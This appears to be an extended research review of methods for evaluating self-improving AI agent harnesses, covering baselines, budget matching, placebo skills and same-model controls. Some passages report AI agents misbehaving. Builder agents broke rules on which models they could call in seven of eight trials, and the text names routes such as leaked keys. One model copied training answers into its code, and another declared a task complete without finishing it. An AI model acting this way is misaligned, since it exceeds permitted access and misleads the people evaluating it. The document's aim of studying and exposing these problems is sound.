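The random-acceptance control uses informed edits but ignores their scores when deciding which to accept. If the real loop accepted 4 of its 99 edits, the control accepts 4 at random. It then returns its last version, because returning the highest-scoring one would mean selecting by score again. This baseline can be very easy to beat. In Hu and Tang's experiments, at most 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace, so a loop that accepted rewrites at random would probably get steadily worse. Beating this control shows that the scores helped to reject bad edits, but it gives little evidence about whether the improver wrote good ones.

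In the census by Chen and colleagues, 19% of studies report a null control, but these controls differ more than the single figure suggests. The coding rule accepts random selection, selection of a fixed share of candidates without feedback, repeated attempts that retain no update, and independent sampling from the same start. Random selection is much easier to beat than independent sampling. Of the 20 established works that Chen and colleagues also coded for comparison, only 4 reported any null control.

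### What counts as the same budget

The search budget is the resources a method uses before it returns its final agent, not those the agent then uses on each new task. Researchers can match methods on the number of proposals or evaluation calls, on tokens, or on money. The choice matters because an informed proposal requires reading long traces, so it uses more tokens and money than a blind one.

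Suppose that scoring a candidate costs the invented team $10. Writing an edit blind costs 50 cents, while writing one after reading the traces costs $10. Each blind edit has a 1% chance of being a real breakthrough, and each informed edit has a 1.5% chance. With 99 proposals each,

informed search: 1 − 0.985^99 ≈ 78% chance of at least one breakthrough

blind search: 1 − 0.99^99 ≈ 63%

But the informed search has cost $1,980, enough for the blind search to try 188 edits and raise its chance of success to about 85%. The informed search is therefore better for the same number of proposals but worse for the same money. When breakthroughs are rare, an informed edit is worth its extra cost only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than it multiplies the cost. Here it multiplies the chance by 1.5 and the cost by 1.9.

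Matching the number of evaluations also roughly matches spending when evaluation accounts for most of the cost. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, put the cost of evaluating one candidate harness at $1 to $10, depending on the model, and describe the cost of designing it as almost negligible. The number of rounds can still understate the number of evaluations. ADAS, an automatic agent designer that Robeyns and colleagues declined to call self-improving, runs for 30 rounds but can make up to 90 evaluations, because it can evaluate a harness again after debugging it.

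Comparing methods by elapsed time can favour yet another one. A loop must wait for each result before writing the next edit, whereas independent proposals can run in parallel. In mathematical experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, where every method had a $20 budget, the simple baselines took 1 to 3 hours per problem and an evolutionary search took about 10 hours. A team with a deadline might prefer the baselines even if they found slightly worse solutions.

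None of these units measures everything a search uses. Chen and colleagues also count data, evaluator calls, failed candidates and human work in the end-to-end cost, which determines whether running the loop was worthwhile. Human work includes tuning, so a team that spends weeks adjusting its own loop and then runs the baseline once with default settings has not matched the budgets.

### Simple baselines against code evolution

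Code evolution is a kind of search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, usually starting from earlier ones that scored well. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system that does this. The system keeps an archive of scored programs, chooses one as a parent, and prompts the model to change it, with other programs included in the prompt. It also filters out near-duplicates, gives more work to the language models whose edits have helped most, and periodically adds to the prompt a summary of what has worked.

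Gideoni and colleagues tested whether this machinery beats two baselines that each fit in a single file of code. *Independent sampling* gives the model the same prompt each time, runs every program it writes, and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* works in generations, with 20 programs each in the mathematical tests. From the second generation on, each prompt also includes three programs from the previous generation and their scores, so the model can build on earlier attempts. These three are drawn at random from the programs that ran without errors, with no preference for higher scores. Both baselines use scores to choose the final program.

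The comparison covered four domains, each with its own budget. Wins and losses in the table are from the baseline's point of view.

| Domain | Budget | Evolutionary method | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
| Harnesses for competition mathematics | 50 evaluated harnesses (about 60 for ShinkaEvolve) | ShinkaEvolve | About even | Not tested |
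| 10 optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 wins | 8 wins |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE, a system built for such competitions | 2 wins, 8 losses | 6 wins, 4 losses |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that in every domain at least one baseline matched or exceeded a purpose-built method. This is accurate, but it counts only the better baseline in each domain, and the two baselines test different things. Independent sampling did worse on most of the mathematical problems and most of the machine-learning competitions, so some use of earlier attempts appears to help in those domains. Sequential sampling did about as well as evolution in both. The benefit may therefore come from showing the model earlier programs that ran, and an elaborate rule for choosing those programs may add little.

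Evolution had some clear wins. On the second autocorrelation inequality, where a higher bound is better, ShinkaEvolve reached 0.8955, compared with 0.8795 for sequential sampling and 0.8739 for independent sampling. Its other two wins over both baselines were narrow. One was in circle packing, where the goal is to fit 26 circles inside a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, compared with 2.63590 for sequential sampling, which caught up when it could spend more than $20. AIDE's four wins over sequential sampling included a large one at identifying authors from their prose, with an error score of 0.29 against 0.40.

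ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 a problem, so one lucky or unlucky run could change a result. ShinkaEvolve wasn't competitive at its default settings, so Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of them, which made the comparison fairer to it. When they matched the methods by number of programs instead of spending, the baselines were only slightly less likely to equal ShinkaEvolve.

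A $20 budget may be too small for a long evolutionary search to show its benefit. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, both baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but AlphaEvolve, a closed-source evolutionary system, reached 593. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap. Gideoni and colleagues point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues on proving mathematical theorems, in which a very simple pipeline stayed competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

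The harness test is the closest of the four to an agent that edits itself. Each method designed a harness that could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question on AIME, a mathematics contest. The methods used the 2024 questions for development, and the final test used the 2025 questions. The harnesses from ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling all lost more than 10% in accuracy from development to the final test. Majority voting, which asks the model the same question 5 or 10 times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat all three on the final test. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the chosen harnesses ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's harness had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a single run.

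Noisy scoring was the main problem for all the searches. Gideoni and colleagues then added a step to independent sampling that scored the most promising harnesses again before choosing one. The chosen harness did about as well as voting with ten answers, and better than any the searches had found without the extra scoring. The comparison between search methods was not perfectly controlled, though, because three different models wrote ShinkaEvolve's harnesses, while independent sampling used only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

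### What people put into the search

A comparison between search methods is unfair if one starts with better advice. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and using a particular optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in all three runs with these hints and in one of three runs with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to establish a difference, because even if the hints had no effect, three of the four successes would fall in the runs with hints one time in five.

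The same hints seem to have hurt the baselines. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect ShinkaEvolve's designers wrote the hints to correct errors it tended to make. Giving every method the same prompt is therefore necessary but may not be enough if someone tuned that prompt for one of them. Gideoni and colleagues used minimal prompts for the main mathematical comparison.

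Changing the problem helped more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem in analysis where lower scores are better, all three methods stopped at 0.3521, just below the earlier record of 0.3523. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. The corresponding choice in a self-improving agent is which parts of the harness the loop may edit. If one loop can add tools and another can edit only the prompt, a difference between their results may reflect those permissions rather than the quality of either improver.

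### Does it help to build on earlier edits?

In Lange and colleagues' own ablation, evolution clearly beat search without memory. They compared three ways of choosing which program to edit next. "Best-of-N" always edited the initial program and gave the model no feedback. Hill climbing always edited the best program so far. ShinkaEvolve's weighted sampling chooses at random, with odds that depend on a program's score and on how often the search has already used it:

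weight = σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1 / (1 + number of offspring)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. The last factor spreads the search by favouring programs with few descendants. Best-of-N improved most slowly. Hill climbing improved quickly and then stalled, while weighted sampling kept improving.

The ablation curves come from circle packing, where the two papers agree, since ShinkaEvolve also beat independent sampling in Gideoni and colleagues' test. They disagree about how far the result extends, perhaps partly because Best-of-N had to start from the same initial program every time, whereas Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling asked for a complete new program. When Lange and colleagues applied ShinkaEvolve to optimisation contests, its edits tended to stay close to the initial solution. A baseline that can only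 edit one starting program may therefore be weaker than one that can write any program. Beating the baseline that only edits shows that it helps to move away from the starting program, which could also be done by writing a new program from scratch.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, isolated the value of memory more directly. They ran an ADAS-style loop, in which a model designs agents one after another, and changed only which designs the model saw before writing the next. In one version, it saw every earlier design. In another, it saw only the seven designs in the starting library, so each new design was independent of the others. In an evolutionary version, it saw the seven best designs so far. In all versions, the model also saw the designs' scores. The table gives average scores over three runs on four benchmarks of reading comprehension,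 multilingual mathematics, general knowledge and graduate-level science.

| Designs the model saw | Best agent, development tasks | Same agent, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting library only | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The best agent in the starting library scored 49.0 on the held-out tasks. The search beat that score by 6.9 points without memory but by only 3.2 points with a full memory, so remembering every design reduced the gain by 3.7 points. A before-and-after comparison of the full-memory loop would have shown the 3.2-point gain but not that memory had reduced it.

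The evolutionary version, which El and colleagues present as the remedy, recovered most of the loss. It led the version without memory by 0.3 points on the development tasks but finished 0.7 points behind it on held-out tasks. With three runs, neither difference means much. The evolutionary version was ahead on reading comprehension and mathematics and behind on the other two benchmarks, so a study that used only one benchmark could have found either version better.

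El and colleagues don't establish why the full memory did harm. A prompt that fills up with mediocre designs may lead the model to write more of them. The harm extended beyond the single best agent. On development tasks, the 15 best agents averaged 44.0 with the full memory and 51.2 without it. Agents designed with the full memory also cost the most to run per question, and those designed without memory cost the least. Designs made without memory were more varied than those from the evolutionary version, and together they solved a wider range of questions than designs from either of the other versions.

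El and colleagues gave the model seven worked designs and their scores even in the version without memory. Their result therefore concerns the value of remembering what the loop has tried. It doesn't test whether reading detailed traces of failed attempts helps a model write better edits.

### What independent sampling reveals about the model

Independent sampling also measures what the model could already do before the loop began. Since no draw depends on an earlier result, the programs reflect only the prompt and what the model learned in training. If a fraction *q* of them reach some target score, the chance that at least one of *k* programs reaches it is

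1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose a model writes a successful program once in 500 attempts on average. Ten attempts have only a 2% chance of producing one, so a quick test would suggest that the task is beyond the model. With 2,000 attempts, the chance is 98%. If an evolutionary loop finds such a program after 600 steps, the success may look like the result of accumulated learning, but the model would probably have written one in 600 independent attempts anyway.

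Experimenters don't need a new run for every budget. Gideoni and colleagues sampled 2,000 programs per mathematical problem and estimated the results of smaller searches from that one batch. If *c* of *n* programs reach the target, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one of them is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. If 4 of the 2,000 programs reach the target, a search with 500 programs would succeed about 68% of the time. The same trick doesn't work for a loop, because each program depends on those before it, and that is one reason why Gideoni and colleagues could describe the baselines' variability better than ShinkaEvolve's.

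A model can succeed in independent sampling without having memorised the answer. The Gemini 2.5 models' training data end in January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's mathematical results came out, so the models could not have copied those results. They more likely combined known optimisation methods in programs that found good solutions. Selecting by score also contributes, because it keeps the best of hundreds of programs. El and colleagues' gain of 6.9 points without memory thus reflects both the model's existing ability to design agents and the benefit of testing many designs and choosing the best.

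The gain over independent sampling is the part of a self-improvement result that depends on the loop's history. If a large batch of independently sampled agents contains none as good as the evolved agent, that is strong evidence that the history mattered. It does not prove that the model could not have written such an agent in a single attempt, since a different prompt or a larger batch might have produced one.

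### Placebo text

An edit that adds instructions also makes the prompt longer and changes its format, and either could affect the score. The same problem arises with skills, files of reusable instructions that an agent reads before a task. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, compared generated skills with a placebo. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one skill for each of four kinds of work: cleaning data, querying databases, running statistical tests and producing reports. The placebo skills explained how to set up office supplies, but they had the same kind of headings, examples and notes as the real skills and were within 1% of their length.

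Under each condition, nine model configurations from three companies attempted 56 tasks three times each. Huang counted a task as solved if at least two attempts passed.

| Condition | All tasks | Data cleaning | Database queries | Statistical tests | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.3% | 57.1% | 88.9% | 29.4% | 97.6% |
| Generated skill | 67.5% | 50.8% | 91.3% | 28.6% | 99.2% |
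| Placebo skill | 66.9% | 52.4% | 89.7% | 27.8% | 97.6% |

The generated skills scored 0.6 points higher than the placebo, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4, and 0.8 points lower than using no skill, with an interval for the difference from −3.8 to 2.0. Huang therefore found no reliable sign that their content helped, and the skills made the average prompt about 4.5 times as long.

A placebo comparison also needs a no-edit condition, because irrelevant instructions can do harm. A real skill may beat its placebo and still leave the agent worse off than it was with no edit. Scores were highest with no edit and lowest with the placebo, both for all tasks together and for statistical tests, although the differences are too small to rule out chance.

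In data cleaning, where the generated skills did worst, some of their general advice conflicted with the task. One task asked the agent to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value. The agent followed the notes and failed. Huang then added a sentence saying that the task's instructions take priority. The overall score rose to 68.7%, which was not a reliable improvement, and data cleaning recovered only to 51.6%.

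Huang's test could have missed a small benefit. Without a skill, the models passed 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time and another 11 less than 30% of the time, so only 17 tasks left much room for a skill to make a visible difference. Huang also didn't test a skill written by an expert, so it is unclear whether even good advice would have raised the scores. Each agent answered in one step, without running code or correcting its errors, so it had less opportunity to use a skill than most coding agents have.

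The generated skills had not been through an improvement loop either. The model wrote each one in a single session, and nobody revised it or chose it from several candidates. To test whether feedback improves skills, a team could add a single-session skill from the same model as a baseline, alongside the placebo and the agent with no skill. If the refined skill beats the placebo but not the single-session skill, its content is useful, but the feedback added nothing.

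## Does the gain survive when the same model edits the agent and runs it?

In many self-improvement loops, a frontier model reads a weaker model's failures and writes instructions for it. When the weaker model's score rises, the gain may show only that the frontier model writes good instructions.

The same-model control tests this by using the same weights and reasoning setting for both the improver and the solver. The reasoning setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers, has to match because an improver on the highest setting and a solver on a low one behave like models of different strength, even if their weights are identical.

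Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, compares twelve earlier methods and finds that seven use the same model to edit the agent and to run it. SICA is one of the seven, although one of its sub-agents ran on o3-mini. In four of the seven, the improver works in its own harness, separate from the agent's. If engineers built that harness, part of the gain still comes from their work, whichever model runs inside it.

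### Where a stronger model can still enter

A loop may call a model at several points besides the writing of edits, and a stronger model can help at any of them:

- Diagnosing failures. Once a stronger model has explained why a run failed, the edit often follows directly from the explanation.
- Summarising traces. Picking ten lines from a long log already involves a judgement about what went wrong.
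- Grading. Where no test suite exists, a model may mark the attempts, and its comments can give away the right answer.
- Generating practice tasks. A stronger model can aim the tasks at the solver's weaknesses and supply worked solutions.
- Choosing the final agent. A stronger model that reads all the candidates may notice a flaw that the development scores missed.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same-model control into its loop. In all nine combinations of three models (MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5) and three benchmarks, the model that ran the agent also proposed its edits. The loop first groups failed runs by what the grader rejected and which agent behaviour led to it. The model then reads a summary of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. An edit passes if it raises the score on at least one of two task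 sets and lowers it on neither.

In their method, an "evaluation system" separate from the proposer groups the failures. Deciding why an agent failed takes judgement, so the control rules out external help only if the same model or a fixed program makes those decisions.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax M2.5's score rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the first task set and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the second. All nine final harnesses scored higher than their seeds on both sets. Zhang and colleagues call the second set held-out, but its scores help determine which edits are accepted, so both are development sets. The acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers either score, which makes a rise on both sets likely even when the edits do little. The size of the gains is therefore better evidence than their consistency.

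An agent can also get outside help without the experimenter's knowledge. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a coding agent builds another agent under limits on which models it may call. The builder could change one parameter in its requests to reach a stronger model from the same provider, use a leaked key for another provider, or run a model locally. Lu and colleagues route all permitted calls through a proxy that logs them, scan the code for forbidden connections, and have an auditing agent read the traces. When they withheld the key that the finished agent needed, the rules were broken in seven of eight trials. Anyone who claims a same-model result can at least publish a log of every call with the model's name and reasoning setting.

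### Crossing improvers with solvers

The same-model control measures the gain when one model both edits the agent and runs it. A crossed design, in which each of several models edits the agent for each of several solvers, also measures the gain from outside help, so the two can be compared.

Let *g*(B, A) be the rise in solver A's held-out score over its seed when model B writes the edits. Then

self-edited gain = *g*(A, A)

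helper's contribution = *g*(B, A) − *g*(A, A)

The self-edited gain still includes any improvement the same resources would have produced without the loop, which has to be subtracted to get the self-generated gain *G*. The helper's contribution is the difference between the two evolved agents' scores, so the seed's score cancels out. This comparison is fair only if both improvers get the same seed agent, tasks and search budget. Matching the budget is awkward because B usually costs more per token, so A could have made more proposals for the same money.

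To measure a solver's ability to use edits, the experimenter holds the improver fixed and compares solvers. The cleanest version gives every solver the same finished harness. If each solver goes through its own loop, the improver sees different failures and writes different edits, so the comparison mixes the solver's ability to use edits with how informative its failures were.

In an invented example, a team tries a cheap model A and a stronger model B in all four combinations of editor and runner, then scores the resulting agents on held-out tasks.

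| Solver | Seed agent | After edits by A | After edits by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| B | 60% | 63% | 75% |

If the team had tested A with only B's edits, it would have reported a gain of 12 points. The grid shows that A gains 6 points from its own edits, so B contributed the other 6.

Replacing A with B as the improver adds 6 points for solver A and 12 for solver B. The difference between those two figures is the interaction:

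[*g*(B, B) − *g*(A, B)] − [*g*(B, A) − *g*(A, A)] = (15 − 3) − (12 − 6) = 6

The interaction is large enough that the benefit of B's edits depends on which model uses them. Perhaps B writes long procedures that only B follows to the end. B's edits add 15 points for B and 12 for A, while A's edits add 6 for A and 3 for B, so which solver gains more depends on which model wrote the edits. A study that tested only one row or column of the table would not have shown this.

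An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two agents because it combines four evolved scores. With 200 held-out tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points for the difference and about 14 for the interaction. The team would need more than a thousand tasks to detect an interaction of 6 points, and more still if the loop's results vary between runs.

### When seven models edit for each other

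*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) reports results from a large part of such a grid. Its seven models ranged from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks were 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, 500 requests from MCP-Atlas that require several calls to real tool servers, and 86 varied jobs from SkillsBench. All seven models edited for three of the six solvers, and three of the models edited for all six. This gives 30 editor-solver pairs per benchmark, three of which have the same model in both roles.

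On each benchmark, every pair started from the same harness and worked through the same tasks with the same prompts and budget. After each batch, the improver read the runs and edited the solver's skills. On MCP-Atlas, it could also edit the system prompt and memory. Each task counted only once, before the improver had seen any attempt at it, so no score could benefit from an edit based on the same task. However, the reported figure averages the whole run, including early tasks that the solver attempted when the harness had barely changed.

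Edit quality varied little with the strength of the improver. Averaged over the three common solvers, the improvers' gains ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.6 to 3.6 on MCP-Atlas, and from 0.7 to 3.8 on SkillsBench. No model wrote the best edits on all three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, the smallest improver produced the largest average gain, 3.8 points against 2.3 for Opus 4.6. In one data-processing task, both models wrote skills with the same five steps, and either skill raised the Opus solver's score from 0.67 to 1. Lin and colleagues advise developers to spend their money on a better solver instead of a better improver.

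Their published scores also allow a direct calculation of the helper's contribution. The table takes Opus 4.6 as the helper.

| Solver | Benchmark | Seed score | Gain from own edits | Gain from Opus 4.6's edits | Helper's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | SWE-bench Verified | 20.7 | +19.3 | +17.3 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | MCP-Atlas | 25.0 | −0.7 | +4.3 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | SkillsBench | 4.7 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −2.3 |
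| Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 73.2 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | MCP-Atlas | 54.0 | +3.0 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | SkillsBench | 24.4 | +1.2 | +3.5 | +2.3 |

The largest gain in the table, 19.3 points, remains in full when the same model edits the agent and runs it. Qwen3-235B did slightly better on software issues with its own edits than with those of a far stronger model. On MCP-Atlas, Qwen3-235B gained nothing from its own edits but 4.3 points from Opus's. A study that tested it only with Opus's edits would have credited the agent with a gain that came from the helper.

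Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, and the tables give only one score for each pair. The 9-billion-parameter improver's lead over Opus on SkillsBench is four tasks out of 258. Whether the improvers differ much also depends on whether their gains are compared in points or as ratios. On MCP-Atlas, the spread of 3 points is small beside the gap between a weak and a strong solver, but the best improver produced six times the gain of the worst. MCP-Atlas was also the only benchmark where the improver could edit more than skills, and the three Claude models ranked in order of strength there. Perhaps a stronger improver matters more when it has more to edit.

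### Why some solvers gain more than others

The benefit from edits varied much more between solvers. On SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength solvers gained most, with Qwen3-235B improving by up to 19.3 points and GPT-OSS-120B by up to 15.8. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points, and the three Claude models gained between 2.4 and 2.8. The pattern was less regular on SkillsBench, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1 points and Qwen3-235B only 1.1.

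Each of these figures is the best of three results, one per improver, so selection inflates them. Haiku's gain of 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified came from Sonnet's edits. Its score fell with edits from the other two improvers, and the average over all three was a gain of 0.3 points.

The strong models may have gained little because they had less room to improve. Opus 4.6 already solved 74.2% of the software issues, so by gaining 2.6 points it fixed a tenth of its failures, while Qwen3-235B fixed about a quarter of its own. Having fewer failures left to fix is therefore only part of the explanation, unless Opus's remaining failures are also harder to fix, which is likely.

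Weak models had plenty of room to improve but often didn't use the edits. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with about 96% for Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. In one run, it named the right skill but put the request inside a longer message, which the harness rejected as badly formatted. Models also didn't always follow the skills they loaded. Claude Sonnet 4.6, grading with the models' names hidden, judged that Opus followed its loaded skills in 76% of cases, Qwen3-235B in 35% and Qwen3-32B in 14%. Sonnet was also one of the models under study, and may have found the Claude models' way of working easier to recognise. In one Qwen3-32B run, the first speech program failed and the model eventually declared the task complete without trying any others, although the skill had told it to.

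These failures make any negative result from a same-model loop harder to interpret. If a weak model edits itself and its score doesn't change, the edits may be poor, or they may be good but the model fails to follow them. Giving the same edits to a stronger solver would separate the two explanations.

### When each model edits only itself

Xu's own experiment, from September 2026, suggested a different conclusion about how much the improver matters. Four models each started from the same 49-line harness, which had a short system prompt, one tool for running commands, and a basic loop. In each of five rounds, each model attempted 60 new tasks from five quite different benchmarks, read the complete records, and rewrote the harness while running inside it. Nobody organised the records for the model or told it which failures to examine. The improvement loop accepted any new version that ran without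 errors and stayed within a limit on added lines.

| Model | Seed agent, held-out tasks | Evolved agent | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 59.01 | +5.26 | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 60.64 | +4.95 | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 55.12 | +1.93 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | 37.24 | −9.23 | −13.8 to −4.8 |

GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each gained less than the stronger model in their family. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is an average of three full-loop reruns, which finished within a point of each other. The other three models ran once. Scores weren't used to choose which version to keep, so the two clear gains can't come from picking a version that scored well by chance.

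Luna's loss came mainly from a sequence of related edits. In the first round, Luna added code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew too long. The code always kept the system prompt and the task description, but in tasks with a simulated user, the user's requests arrived later and could be deleted. Without information it needed, the agent repeated its work and its runs grew longer. Luna treated the long runs as pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the history the agent kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. On one benchmark of simulated phone apps, the final agent read the user's request and then deleted it in 89 of 100 runs. The share of runs that hit the time limit rose from 6% to 31%.

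A loop that compared scores would probably have rejected some of these edits. Xu left out that check to give the model as much freedom as possible, so the experiment measures how good a model's edits are when nothing filters out the bad ones.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Lin and colleagues changed the improver while holding the solver fixed. In Xu's study, each model edited only itself, so the improver and solver changed together. A stronger model in that study may have gained more because it wrote better edits, used them better, or both. The two studies measured different effects, so their results can both be right.

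The earlier study's three same-model pairs are the nearest equivalent to Xu's comparison. On MCP-Atlas, Opus gained 3.4 points from its own edits and Sonnet gained 3.0, while Qwen3-235B lost 0.7. On SkillsBench, they gained 4.6, 1.2 and 1.1 points respectively. On software issues, however, the weakest of the three models gained most. Results on two of the three benchmarks are thus consistent with Xu's finding that stronger models gain more from editing themselves, although differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

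The improvers also made different kinds of edits. Lin and colleagues mostly let theirs write skills, and a solver can ignore a bad skill. Xu's improvers could rewrite the code that decides what the model sees, so one mistake could hurt performance on nearly every task of a certain kind. Xu's improvers also had to find the causes of failure across five benchmarks at once. Even a small model may be able to write a good short guide to a familiar kind of task, while redesigning control code safely may require a strong one.

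Luna's other results support this interpretation. In an exploratory run on Terminal-Bench 2.1 alone, Luna raised its held-out score from 51.7% to 62.1% by editing itself, and two more runs with different batch sizes ended at the same score. Xu ran these experiments at the maximum reasoning setting, while the main study used the high setting, so either the narrower task or the extra reasoning could explain the improvement. Luna also scored 8.3 points above its seed when it ran in Codex, a harness built by OpenAI's engineers, so it can benefit from a good harness, and its trouble in the main study was in writing the edits.

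A direct test would have Sol edit Luna's harness. This would be cheap at Xu's prices. Luna's attempts at the training tasks cost $42, Sol's editing sessions cost at most $27 per run, and scoring one Luna harness on the held-out tasks costs about $75. If Luna gained several points with Sol's edits, the improver's strength would clearly matter in this setting.

### One model that edits itself mid-task

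In *BOXBOX*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a gain with Luna at the same high reasoning setting where it had made its own performance worse in Xu's main study. In each task, an agent has four hours to make a real software project run faster. The agent can pause at any point, review its work so far, rewrite its harness, and continue the same task with the new version. A separate program checks each new version and restores the old one if the new one fails to start.

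On 50 tasks with three runs each, BOXBOX reached an average speedup of 1.70 times, compared with 1.44 times for the same model with an unchanged harness. Both had four hours in total, including time for reviews, and BOXBOX spent less on model calls, at $16.43 per run against $23.22. The gain therefore holds when the model and time budget are the same, which is true of few other results here. People still supplied a guide that tells the agent how to conduct a review.

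Tan and colleagues also had Luna improve a harness on 40 practice projects, then used the result unchanged on the 50 test projects. This version reached a speedup of only 1.28 times, worse than the harness it started from. One of Luna's edits added a check that blocked the agent from submitting code without proof of a real speedup, but on some test projects the check searched the wrong directory for that proof. In one run, it blocked 473 submissions over almost four hours.

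Luna thus performed worse both times it wrote a harness for a broad range of future tasks, and better when it worked on one benchmark or one project. Whether a gain survives when the same model edits and runs the agent seems to depend on both the model and how broadly the edits have to generalise. An evolved harness that helps with only one project is still useful to its owner, but it can't be tested on held-out tasks in the usual way.

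### Designs the model remembers

The same-model control does not remove what the model learned in training, including published agent designs and their source code. If its developer trained it on a stronger model's outputs, it may have learned the stronger model's advice too.

In Xu's experiment, all four models added the same three features within two rounds: cutting off very long outputs, limiting how long a command may run, and shortening the conversation history. Codex and Claude Code already have the first two. The models had almost no internet access while editing, but they may well have seen similar code in training. Still, they didn't reproduce everything they knew, since Xu's instructions mentioned skills, memory and sub-agents as possible additions and none of the evolved harnesses contained any. The features they did add solved problems in the first batch of runs, such as commands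 that printed millions of characters.

The evidence is consistent with the model recalling standard solutions and using the records to select the ones needed. Sampling independently from the same model without the records would show how many of these features it writes anyway.

### Correct answers from the grader

Even when the same model edits the agent and runs it, the grader supplies outside information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) examined self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and tries again. They found that some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers and could not spoil a right one. This help raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from about 76% to 84%, but without it accuracy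 fell slightly, to about 75%.

Such labels can raise a model's score without any further reasoning. Suppose a model answers 75% of a five-option quiz correctly, and the grader marks which answers are wrong. If the model replaces each wrong answer with a random choice from the other four options, it gets a quarter of them right, and its score rises to about 81%. If it keeps eliminating options this way, it reaches 100% after four rounds.

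Later work narrowed the conclusion. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) found that self-correction works well when the model has reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running its code. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) describes models that could improve their answers without labels at test time, although their training relied on correct answers. The pattern also appears in harness evolution. The harness that Wang and colleagues evolved on Terminal-Bench beat the original only when the improver had unit tests.

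An improver that sees the correct answers to development tasks can also copy them. In one of Xu's exploratory runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text and reference answers of training tasks into its own code. Its score on those tasks rose from 31.7% to 55.0%, but its held-out score rose only from 44% to 47%. Held-out tasks expose such copying as long as the agent can't see their answers either.

A team can test how much the loop's real gains depended on the grader by running the same-model loop three times: with the grader's full output, with only pass or fail marks, and with the model's own opinion of its work. Held-out tasks don't show this dependence. How much of it is acceptable depends on where the agent will be used. A programmer who wants faster software can time the program and run its tests, so an agent that needs those signals can keep improving after release. An agent that answers research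 questions will have no answer key, so only the third run shows whether it could keep improving itself.

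## Would a human expert have done as well with the same effort?

A self-improvement loop can turn a poor agent into an ordinary one. Suppose the seed agent has no command for searching files. A loop that adds one may raise the held-out score by ten points, even with the same model in both roles, but most engineers would have added that command right away. A team can compare the loop's gain with ordinary engineering by using an expert-designed equivalent, which is a harness that a skilled person builds for the same model and tasks.

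### Why almost any edit helps a weak seed agent

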